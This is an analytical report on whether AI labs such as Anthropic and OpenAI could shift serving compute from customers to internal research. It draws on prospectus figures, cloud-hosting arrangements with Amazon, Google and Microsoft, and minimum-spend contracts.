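# Could AI labs take computing capacity back from their customers? Cloud ownership, contracts and service guarantees as limits

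## What does it mean to move serving capacity to research, and how much is there to move?

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, use computer chips for training and inference. Training makes a model by processing enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, as chips in a data centre do when somebody asks Anthropic's Claude to repair a program or OpenAI's ChatGPT to translate a letter. Business customers mostly pay for inference by the token, a small piece of text or other data that the model processes.

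Serving capacity is the chips, power and network used to run inference for customers. Research compute is the computing a lab uses internally for experiments, training and AI agents that work for its own researchers. It therefore includes some inference: when an agent writes code for a lab's own staff, the chips running it count as research compute because the work is not for a customer.

A withdrawal is a decision by a lab or its supplier to take serving capacity away from customers and use it for something else. It can be partial. For example, a lab might close a free service, tighten usage caps or retire an old model that some customers still like, and give the freed chips to its researchers.

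Moving serving capacity to research requires little physical change, because training and inference can run on the same kinds of chip and labs have software to shift work among them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software, years in the making, that Anthropic uses to assign jobs to Nvidia and AMD chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium across several clouds. With such software, the simplest way to withdraw capacity is for engineers to stop sending customers' requests to a group of machines and run a research job there instead. Ownership complicates this, because virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to cloud companies, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. The cloud companies also run some of the customer services themselves.

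### Why a lab might prefer research to sales

Serving capacity earns money, so a lab needs a reason to give it up. The main possible reason is that AI systems may become able to do AI research. Recruiting a human researcher takes months, but a lab can copy an AI agent immediately if it has enough chips to run both the copy and the experiments it designs. If the agents are good enough, the speed of research depends heavily on how much compute the lab can give them, and their research produces better models, which make better agents for the next round. People in the field call this cycle recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop".

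Anthropic appears to take the idea seriously as business strategy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the prospectus Anthropic filed with US securities regulators on 26 October 2026, ahead of its sale of shares to the public. He concluded that closing the loop is the core business plan, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. This is one reader's summary of a document meant for investors. It is decent evidence that Anthropic regards automated research as a commercial necessity, but much weaker evidence that the company would turn customers away to automate research sooner.

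A lab could buy more chips instead of taking capacity from its customers, but new capacity is slow to arrive. Anthropic typically signs contracts for it 12 to 18 months ahead and pays well above its long-term rates for anything it needs at short notice, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). The serving fleet is already installed and running, which makes it attractive to a lab that thinks the next few months will decide a race.

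Anthropic's legal form leaves its directors some room to make such a choice. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The board could cite that purpose to defend withdrawing capacity from customers. But customers who have built their businesses on Claude are arguably among the people materially affected, so they could appeal to the same duty.

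Labs have strong commercial reasons to keep serving customers. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and sales also help a lab get future chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) attributes Anthropic and OpenAI's ability to claim a rising share of the world's compute to revenue growth and the investment that follows it. A lab that stops selling has more research compute this quarter but probably less in two years. Its customers also may not come back. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers paying for what they use (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026), and many contracts let the customer cut usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has also promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. To generate the cash, it told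 investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

So a withdrawal makes sense only to leaders who believe the added research is worth more than the lost sales plus the chips those sales would have paid for. This is hard to believe about a total, permanent withdrawal, but much easier to believe about withdrawing a fifth of the fleet for three months.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

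The best recent evidence of how any lab divides its computing spending between customers and research comes from Anthropic's prospectus, but press accounts of it conflict. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers (its "cost of revenue") and another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, for a total of $12.1 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $8.945 billion for all compute and infrastructure in the same six months. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, puts the same costs at 55% of $16.3 billion in revenue, which agrees with EconoTimes.

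The $9.7 billion cannot be compute alone, because it exceeds the company's entire compute line by about $750 million. Most likely, the two sets of figures divide the same costs in different ways. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17.0 billion. That total can be divided by what the company bought, in which case $8.9 billion went to compute and infrastructure, regardless of who used them. It can also be divided by purpose, into cost of revenue, research and development, selling and administration. Kahn's two figures fit the division by purpose, with $4.9 billion left over for selling and administration. If this explanation is right, the $9.7 billion is the whole research and development budget, including salaries, stock awards and data as well as chips, and Kahn mistakenly described it as computing.

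This is an inference from arithmetic, but OpenAI's accounts show how far research and development spending can exceed the part spent on compute. Epoch AI puts the company's research and development expenses in 2025 at $19 billion, of which only about $8 billion went on compute.

If the $2.4 billion was all compute and covered all inference for customers, serving would have taken 27% of Anthropic's compute bill, leaving $6.5 billion, or 73%, for research. That serving share looks low. It implies that Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue, a gross margin of 85%, while Epoch AI's working range for the company's 2025 margin was 40% to 80%. It also implies that serving costs rose by 135% in a year while revenue rose fourteenfold. Cheaper inference and higher-priced products could explain some of that, as could accounting, since companies sometimes record the cost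 of free or trial use as marketing.

If compute instead made up the same fraction of research and development spending at Anthropic as at OpenAI, about 42%, research compute would have cost $4.1 billion. That is a little under half of the total, and the rest would have gone to serving customers. There is no strong reason to expect the two companies' ratios to match, so the calculation mainly shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption. The public numbers support only a rough range for the serving share, roughly between a quarter and a half. Epoch AI concluded that more than half of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, which is compatible with most of that range.

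Anthropic has said that it earns more than two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spends on compute. That spending includes research, so customers bring in more revenue per dollar of serving capacity than the ratio suggests, and withdrawing that capacity would cost correspondingly more in lost sales. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company-research firm, similarly notes that the ratio does not establish a gross margin. It was discussing the third quarter of 2026, when compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion and the ratio slipped to 1.72.

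### OpenAI, and the size of the fleets

Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, which corresponds to roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents. This unit allows different kinds of chips to be added together. One H100 equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the rated number of 8-bit calculations per second of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI spent a reported $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. The split between research and customers may have changed as spending grew.

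Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had total costs of $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13.07 billion, with close to half of those costs paid to one supplier, Microsoft. The figures come from OpenAI's accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified.

Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute each of five leading developers was using at the end of 2025, for research and customers together. Epoch AI considers each interval in the table 90% likely to contain the true value.

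| Lab | Estimate, in millions of H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | The company's own figure for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power, checked against known sites |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
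| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Company statements about two data centres |

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI converted that power into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill, gave 1.64 million, close to the first. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor and so not a neutral source, but the size of one Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic makes a total above one million plausible. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to determine how much of the parent company's fleet goes to frontier AI and how much to advertising, recommendations and cloud customers, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its split involves guesswork.

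Combining the totals and the splits gives a rough estimate of how much capacity a lab could move to research. OpenAI had just over 800,000 H100 equivalents outside research at the end of 2025, and moving all of them would have nearly doubled its research compute. Anthropic probably had fewer than 600,000 outside research. About a tenth of Anthropic's total capacity ran Claude for cloud companies' customers, and Epoch AI cautions that a developer may be unable to redirect such machines. The OpenAI estimate excludes them. Weak evidence suggests that DeepMind used about a million H100 equivalents for research, which would leave around 600,000 for serving.

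These numbers are a year old, and the industry grows several times over each year. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100 equivalents, and the Indiana campus added about 200,000 more in the first half of the year. Epoch AI cited forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI would each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which with better chips would mean about four times the computing capacity of a year before. If OpenAI still uses half its fleet for serving, its serving capacity now exceeds three million H100 equivalents.

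### Why spending is an imperfect measure of chips

Most of the evidence on how labs divide their compute is in dollars, but withdrawing capacity from customers would move chips, and the amount of computing a dollar buys varies a great deal. SpaceX has agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Epoch AI estimates that those chips are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, which makes the price roughly $4.50 per H100 equivalent per hour. The going rate on long contracts in August 2025 was $1.30 to $1.60, so a dollar in the newer deal buys about a third as much computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term compute at premium prices. Its spending rose 77% from the previous quarter, but its fleet presumably grew by less.

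Spending is also an unreliable way to compare computing capacity between labs. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its estimated power capacity at the end of the year was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its machines late in the year, so they added little to the annual bill. It also relies on Amazon's and Google's own chips, which tend to be cheaper than Nvidia's. Differences in chip prices could also distort estimates of how a single lab divides its capacity between research and serving, if researchers get the newest chips and customers' requests go to older or cheaper ones.

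Accounting adds a further distortion. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a cloud service and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic accounts for these more like investments, spreading the cost over time. Two identical racks can therefore appear differently in the books. In either case, the expense records the capacity Anthropic has paid to have available. Zinner notes that its compute costs did not vary with demand during the period, so an idle chip costs the same as one answering requests.

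Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to require better numbers. Anthropic's filing omits how many tokens its models processed for customers, what each token cost to produce, and how much of the contracted capacity has been delivered or is in use. With those figures, an outsider could estimate the size of the serving fleet directly.

### Three limits on a withdrawal

Whether a lab can move chips from serving customers to research depends first on who controls them. The lab can reassign a chip only if its own engineers schedule the work on it, or if the company that does so agrees. Ownership matters less, because a lab with full use of a rented data centre can usually change what runs there, while a lab whose model runs inside a cloud company's service may not be able to.

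A lab can be technically able to redirect a machine and still owe a customer the service it was providing. How much that obligation restrains the lab depends on what it promised and on the remedy if it breaks the promise. If the remedy is a small discount on the next month's bill, withdrawing the service costs the lab little. A court order to keep serving would restrain it much more.

Money would limit even a lab that had complete control of its chips and no contractual duties to anyone. After a withdrawal, the chips would cost the same but bring in less revenue. Zinner reports that Anthropic's agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon require minimum payments "regardless of actual usage", so using the machines differently would not lower the bill. A lab with large reserves could pay from savings at first, but the expense would limit how long it could keep the chips away from paying customers.

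## Who operates the machines that answer customers' requests?

Several companies can be involved in providing the computing capacity of a single AI chip, and phrases such as "Anthropic's compute" don't distinguish between the five roles they fill. The chip owner paid for the hardware. The site owner provides the building and the electricity. The cloud operator keeps the machines working and gives tenants access to them over a network. The scheduler decides which job runs on which machine at any moment. The seller contracts with the customer whose request the machine answers.

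Anthropic shares these roles with its suppliers in different ways. SpaceX, for example, owns Nvidia chips and rents them to Anthropic, which sells the service that runs on them. Forlini puts these deals at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. The Anthropic Direct programme amounts to Anthropic setting up its own data centres, but outside partners will find the land and power, manage the buildings and lease the computing to Anthropic.

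A lab's ability to take capacity back from customers depends most on who schedules work on the chips. A chip owner in a dispute with its tenant can cut off access, but that ends the service without giving the lab a machine for research. A seller can stop taking orders, but whoever schedules the work still decides what the idle chips do next.

### A request to a lab-operated service

In a lab-operated service, the lab schedules the capacity that runs customers' requests, even if it rents the machines. For example, if a software company sends faulty code to Claude through Anthropic's own API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another, the request may go to a data centre that Anthropic rents, but Anthropic still schedules the capacity it runs on.

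Anthropic's servers first check the customer's credentials and rate limit, which caps how much the customer may use in a given time. Anthropic could refuse the request at this point, or lower the cap so that fewer requests arrive. Its software then picks a group of chips that already holds a copy of the model. Anthropic would take capacity back at this step, and could do so by letting the group finish its current requests and then giving it research work.

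While the chips compute the answer, the data centre's owner could shut them down by cutting the power or the network connection. But that would leave the machines idle, and giving them to another tenant while Anthropic was still paying would presumably breach the lease. Finally, Anthropic returns the answer and charges the customer. It could stop selling answers, but its scheduler would still have to assign the chips other work.

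The best public evidence that Anthropic controls what runs on the machines it rents is the software it uses to assign jobs across its suppliers' chips. In its prospectus, Anthropic called this software a "proprietary orchestration layer" and said it lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier. The software could hardly do either if the cloud companies decided what ran on those machines.

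*Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic's guide for customers who reach its service through an account with Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), says that their requests may go to Anthropic's "primary cloud" and that parts of the service may move without notice. By default, Anthropic may process a request in any data centre it operates worldwide. Customers who want their requests to stay in the United States pay 10% more.

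That option slightly limits Anthropic, which can't free an American machine by sending those customers' requests abroad. Even with the software, it's uncertain how quickly Anthropic can turn an inference machine into a training machine and whether every supplier's contract allows it. Anthropic also warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", in which case the lab would lose that capacity altogether.

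### A request to Amazon Bedrock

In a cloud-operated service, a cloud company runs the lab's model and schedules the computing capacity the model uses. AWS sells models from several developers this way through Amazon Bedrock.

If the same software company sends its code to Claude through Bedrock instead, AWS checks the company's credentials and its quota, which is two million input tokens a minute by default. AWS then chooses where to process the request. If the company has picked the global option, AWS can use any region where Claude is available. Otherwise, it keeps the request within the region or group of regions the company named.

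The request goes to a copy of Claude in what AWS calls a model deployment account, a separate administrative area for one developer's models. The developer cannot access this account, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS computes the answer on its own machines, returns it and bills the customer.

AWS could stop serving requests at any of these steps by lowering the quota, routing requests elsewhere, or unloading Claude from a group of chips and using the chips for something else. Anthropic can't do any of this on the machines themselves, because its staff "have no access to the inference infrastructure", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*.

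Anthropic seems to have some say over how much the largest Bedrock customers can use Claude. A customer can request up to five million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens a minute without Anthropic's approval, which implies that larger requests need it. Anthropic could refuse those larger requests to reduce the number of chips Bedrock needs for Claude, but Amazon would still decide how to reassign the freed chips.

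AWS's own staff cannot sign in to the machines either, a design known as "zero operator access". According to OpenAI's guide to using its models on Bedrock, AWS operators have no technical means of getting into the underlying computers or reading customers' data. This restriction concerns privacy, and AWS must still be able to start, stop and reassign machines remotely to run the service.

Epoch AI warned that a developer may lack operational control over this kind of cloud-hosted compute. For Claude on Bedrock, the documentation supports the stronger claim that Anthropic cannot reassign the machines without Amazon's cooperation.

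According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for the compute behind cloud-hosted Claude, records all the revenue as its own, and then reportedly gives the cloud company about half of the gross margin. Anthropic therefore bears the cost of chips it cannot schedule. An estimate of its spending would not distinguish these from chips it could immediately give to its researchers.

### Who runs Claude and OpenAI's models on each cloud

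Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in a form that Anthropic operates. Amazon and Google also offer it in a form that they operate themselves. The two forms have such similar names that a customer could easily buy the wrong one.

| Service | Who runs the inference | Whose infrastructure | Who sends the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API, bought directly | Anthropic | Capacity Anthropic rents | Anthropic |
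| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic-managed, possibly outside AWS | AWS |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Google |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google Cloud | Google |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft Azure | Microsoft |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Capacity Anthropic manages | Microsoft |
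| OpenAI models in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft Azure | Microsoft |

AWS and Anthropic agree on who operates Claude services on Amazon's cloud. According to a comparison published by AWS, Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and manages its rate limits, while AWS does both for Bedrock. AWS also warns customers that Claude Platform is a third-party product outside AWS's standard security certifications and audits. AWS would have little reason to discourage regulated customers this way if it ran the service itself.

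Anthropic adds that Claude Platform on AWS has a separate capacity pool from both its direct API and Bedrock. The separation from Bedrock is a real boundary because a different company runs Bedrock's machines. Anthropic operates both Claude Platform on AWS and the direct API, so the separation between those two is probably just how it divides its own fleet, and it could presumably change that division.

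According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google runs that service and sets its quotas. Google also decides when to retire each model, on dates that can differ from Anthropic's own. If Anthropic retired an old model to free chips for research, Google could keep running it for its own customers. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* lists both this service and one that Anthropic manages, which also runs in Google's cloud and appears on the customer's Google invoice.

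Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, is harder to classify. Customers choose whether Claude runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud or on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes both options as Anthropic-operated services. Microsoft agrees that Anthropic operates the inference in the Azure version and provides the service-level agreement, a contract term that promises a measured standard of service. But the hardware in that version belongs to Azure, and Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that this hardware handles every stage, from receiving the request to computing the answer.

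Anthropic runs inference on those Azure machines, but it may not be free to use them for research. Microsoft may have supplied them only for Foundry customers. If so, Anthropic could stop answering requests on them but would need Microsoft's consent to start a training run. This doubt doesn't apply to the option hosted on Anthropic's infrastructure, which is the only way to get Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, through Foundry.

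OpenAI's models came to Amazon's cloud more recently, in a limited preview announced on 28 April (OpenAI, 2026). The GPT-5.6 models became generally available on Bedrock in July, and Amazon (2026) describes them as running on Bedrock's own inference engine. AWS controls access, availability and billing, and by default it does not share the content of requests with OpenAI. The evidence that OpenAI's staff cannot reach the machines is a little less direct than for Anthropic, because it comes from AWS's general rule for model developers, but nothing in either company's description suggests an exception.

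### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has two roles in running OpenAI's models. It rents machines to OpenAI, as Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave also do, and OpenAI uses them for its own services and research. Microsoft also runs copies of OpenAI's models on machines it keeps, sells access to them through Azure, and uses them in its own products. OpenAI could move the rented machines from ChatGPT to research, but it couldn't do the same with the machines Microsoft keeps.

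Microsoft can run OpenAI's models because it has a licence to the technology. The two companies announced in October 2025 that Microsoft's rights to the models and products would last through 2032. Until they changed the financial terms in April 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from the models Microsoft hosted and did not pay for the computing. Since then it has received no share of that revenue, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's models launched on Bedrock the same month, so Microsoft is no longer the only large cloud company able to host them.

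The new terms leave OpenAI with little claim on these machines. It didn't pay for them under the old arrangement and it earns nothing from them now. Microsoft no longer has to share the revenue, so it has a stronger reason to use them to serve customers. Even if OpenAI closed its own API to free chips for research, businesses could probably still buy its existing models from Microsoft. That would reduce the effect on customers, though they might have to wait if many moved at once.

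Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft-hosted inference used about 25% as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. At the end of 2025, that 25% would have been about 435,000 H100 equivalents. These chips are probably in addition to the 800,000 or so that OpenAI appeared to have outside research, and they should not count towards the capacity it could take back from customers.

### How much of Anthropic's serving do the clouds control?

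Cloud-provider marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The 48% amounts to about $7.8 billion. It is a share of revenue, so it does not necessarily mean that cloud companies control nearly half of the machines that serve Claude.

But a customer's bill does not show which company schedules the work on the machines. Customers pay for Claude Platform on AWS through AWS Marketplace, but Anthropic operates it and may process the requests outside AWS. Claude in Foundry appears on an Azure bill, but Anthropic remains the seller, according to Tech Wire Asia. Some companies also buy Claude Enterprise, a subscription for their staff, through AWS Marketplace.

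Customers have financial reasons, unrelated to where the chips are, to buy Claude through a cloud provider. Many large companies have committed to spend a certain amount with a provider, and Microsoft and Google let eligible customers count Claude towards that commitment. Such a company may prefer to spend some of the committed money on Claude rather than open a new account with Anthropic.

The definition of "marketplaces" could also matter. AWS bills for Bedrock as a native service, separately from AWS Marketplace, so a narrow definition might exclude Bedrock and leave the 48% consisting largely of sales that Anthropic serves itself. The 2023 figure of 11% suggests a broader definition. Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Foundry did not exist that year, so the revenue probably came mainly from services that Amazon and Google operated. The Azure-hosted version of Claude became generally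 available only in June 2026, too late to contribute much to the first half. Cloud companies therefore probably operated the services behind a good part of the 48%, but the revenue figure alone cannot show how much.

An upper limit is easier to estimate. If cloud companies scheduled the machines behind every marketplace sale, and a dollar of those sales needed as much computing as a dollar of Anthropic's other sales, cloud companies would control 48% of the capacity that serves Claude. Serving takes between a quarter and a half of Anthropic's total compute, so they would control 12% to 24% of the total.

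Epoch AI estimated that cloud-hosted Claude accounted for about a tenth of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. It started from the $360 million that cloud companies reportedly received that year as their share of revenue from Claude. Under Epoch AI's working range for Anthropic's gross margin, the clouds' half of the gross profit came to 20% to 40% of each sale. Epoch AI therefore judged that cloud-hosted Claude brought in roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue, and based its compute estimate on this.

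The 2026 share could be higher than that because marketplace sales have grown so much, or about the same if most of the growth came through products that Anthropic operates. Either way, Anthropic schedules at least half of its serving capacity and probably more. The clouds control the rest, which makes a complete withdrawal difficult but does much less to prevent a partial one.

### Removing a model from a cloud without getting the chips

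A lab that cannot schedule work on a cloud company's machines might still be able to remove its model from them. It can certainly decline to supply new models. The licence between them determines whether the lab can recall a model the cloud company already has. Google can set its own retirement dates for Claude, which suggests that a lab cannot always recall its model.

If Anthropic persuaded Amazon to remove Claude from Bedrock, a large number of Amazon's machines would become idle. Amazon could use them to run OpenAI's models or its own AI products, or rent them to somebody else, so Anthropic would lose the sales without gaining any computing capacity.

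Anthropic could try to rent the machines back from Amazon. It already pays for the computing behind Claude on Bedrock, so it could offer to keep paying if Amazon moved those machines into the pool that Anthropic schedules. Amazon would lose its share of the profit on Claude and would have to disappoint its own customers, so it would probably want a higher price. A deal is possible, but Anthropic would have to negotiate it, whereas its engineers can reassign the machines behind its own API themselves.

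If Anthropic withdrew Claude from Bedrock, it could even have less compute for research, because many customers would send their requests to Anthropic's own services, which would then need more of the chips that Anthropic controls. Anthropic tells customers that they can use more than one of its platforms and switch between them when one fails. Some customers couldn't switch, including organisations whose rules require AWS to be the only company that processes their data.

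A lab short of research compute would do better to move customers from its own API to the cloud companies' services. Anthropic could tighten its API limits, encourage customers to use Bedrock or Google's version instead, and give the freed machines to its researchers. Customers would keep access to Claude, and Anthropic would keep part of the revenue. But the cloud companies would need enough spare chips for the extra work, and they probably have few while Anthropic is paying premium prices for short-term capacity.

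## What do the labs' contracts with their compute suppliers allow?

Anthropic schedules the work on at least half of the machines that serve Claude, but it rents those machines, and its suppliers can restrict by contract how it uses them. No publicly known term forbids an AI lab from moving rented chips from customers' requests to research. However, the largest contracts are confidential, and outsiders know them mostly through summaries in Anthropic's prospectus. The summaries give detailed financial terms, including how much Anthropic must pay, until when, and what would let it stop.

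### How a minimum-spend commitment works

In a minimum-spend commitment, or take-or-pay contract, a customer promises to pay a supplier a set sum over a set period whether or not it uses the capacity. Cloud companies ask for these commitments because they must build data centres and buy chips long before they can charge for them. In return, the customer gets a claim on machines that might otherwise go to someone else.

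A true-up is a payment that covers the shortfall if a cloud customer spends less than it promised. Suppose a lab promises to spend at least $1.2 billion with a cloud company over a year and rents machines that cost $100 million a month. It plans to use three-quarters of them to serve its own customers and a quarter for research. The table shows what the lab would pay over the year if it kept to that plan, moved machines to research, or handed some back.

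| What the lab does | Ordinary charges | True-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the plan | $1.2 billion | None | $1.2 billion |
| Moves a quarter of the machines from customers to research | $1.2 billion | None | $1.2 billion |
| Hands a quarter of the machines back | $0.9 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion |

A lab that moves machines from customers to research still pays rent on them, so its spending stays at the minimum and it owes no true-up, whatever it runs on them. If it returns a quarter of the machines to the supplier, it saves $300 million in ordinary charges but owes a $300 million true-up.

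Returning machines saves the lab money only if it has rented more than its committed minimum. If it had rented $200 million of machines beyond that minimum, it could return them and save the $200 million. It has to pay for the committed machines whether or not it uses them, so if it stops serving customers on them, it may as well give them to its researchers.

### Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft

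Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft all work roughly this way. Its SpaceX agreements are easier to leave, because either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice from early 2027, according to Zinner. The figures below come from the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, as summarised in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Sean calculated the yearly averages, and actual payments will probably start below them and rise as the suppliers deliver more machines.

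| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Yearly average | What lets Anthropic cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | A serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | A serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | A serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or, for individual blocks of capacity, a failure to deliver them |

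The three minimums total $276.2 billion. Google's had been $114.5 billion in the first version of the prospectus, a week earlier. Anthropic cannot end any of the three contracts on the grounds that it has lost customers or needs less computing than it expected.

The Google and Amazon contracts include true-ups, which Zinner describes as subject to "certain adjustments and exceptions" whose details are not public. Late delivery may well be one of the exceptions, since it would be odd to charge a tenant for machines that do not exist yet. Microsoft's contract explicitly lets Anthropic cancel a block if Microsoft has not handed it over on time. Delays could well happen, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving behind schedule. But a lab that wants more research compute would probably rather wait for late machines than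 cancel them.

It is also unclear how often the suppliers check Anthropic's spending against the minimum. Anthropic could spend little in one year and catch up later if they check only at the end of the contract, but if they check every year, it might have to pay any shortfall within months. The timing would matter if Anthropic wanted to return machines, but hardly at all if it kept them for research.

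Claude on Amazon Bedrock is a harder case because Amazon schedules those machines while Anthropic pays for them. It is not publicly known whether the payments count towards the $110 billion. If they do, removing Claude from Bedrock would lower Anthropic's spending with Amazon and might leave a shortfall. Anthropic could avoid the shortfall by renting the same machines for its own use, if Amazon agreed. Moving capacity out of its own API would not create this problem, so the true-up may give Anthropic one more reason to start any withdrawal with the services it runs itself.

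Accounts of the prospectus describe when Anthropic can leave these three contracts, but give much less detail about when a supplier could suspend service. A restriction on use would have little force without a right to suspend service, so this is the most important gap in what outsiders know about the contracts.

### What the published totals count

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $540 billion to $900 billion. The latest, from the amendment of 10 November, is $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), this total covers purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, and $70.7 billion of it is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026.

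AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports that about half of the $900.9 billion, $451.2 billion, is for leases that had not begun by the end of September. Some of these leases depend on conditions, such as the landlord obtaining permits or finance. Anthropic cannot take this capacity away from customers because no customer is using it yet. AIStockWire also keeps a separate count of signed compute contracts, which excludes data-centre leases to avoid counting the same capacity twice.

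| Total for Anthropic | Who gives it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, from the October filing | $417 billion of signed deals, plus an estimate for Google's TPU chips in 2028–2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, from the October filing | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Sean, from the 2 November amendment | Compute and infrastructure commitments |
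| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes, from the 10 November amendment | Purchase and lease obligations, including some signed after September |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire's own count, 14 November | Signed compute contracts at their maximum value, without data-centre leases |

Anthropic's table of obligations excludes an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU chips in 2028–2031 because the price and quantity are still uncertain.

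Some of the rest isn't firm either. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counted $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or that include a right to terminate. Anthropic expects to incur only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027, so its bills for the next year are much firmer than those for the 2030s.

### Chips leased through Broadcom

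Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, has become Anthropic's main supplier of leased equipment, with $161 billion of leases. When Anthropic buys a cloud service, the cloud company owns the machines and keeps them running. Under an equipment lease, Anthropic can use particular racks of chips for a fixed term but must arrange a building, power and maintenance separately.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys TPU racks as they become available and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses Anthropic's rent to repay the investors. If the rent stops, Broadcom has promised to cover part of the investors' losses, and it can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

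As long as Anthropic pays the rent, these parties have little reason to care what it uses the chips for. The investors want their interest, and Broadcom, unlike Google, Amazon and Microsoft, does not sell a product that competes with Claude. A lease of this kind therefore probably gives Anthropic more freedom than a cloud contract.

Anthropic warned investors that certain "payment or performance defaults" could make a large part of its lease obligations due immediately, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. A performance default is a failure to meet a contract requirement other than payment. Those requirements could include a restriction on how Anthropic uses the chips, if there is one.

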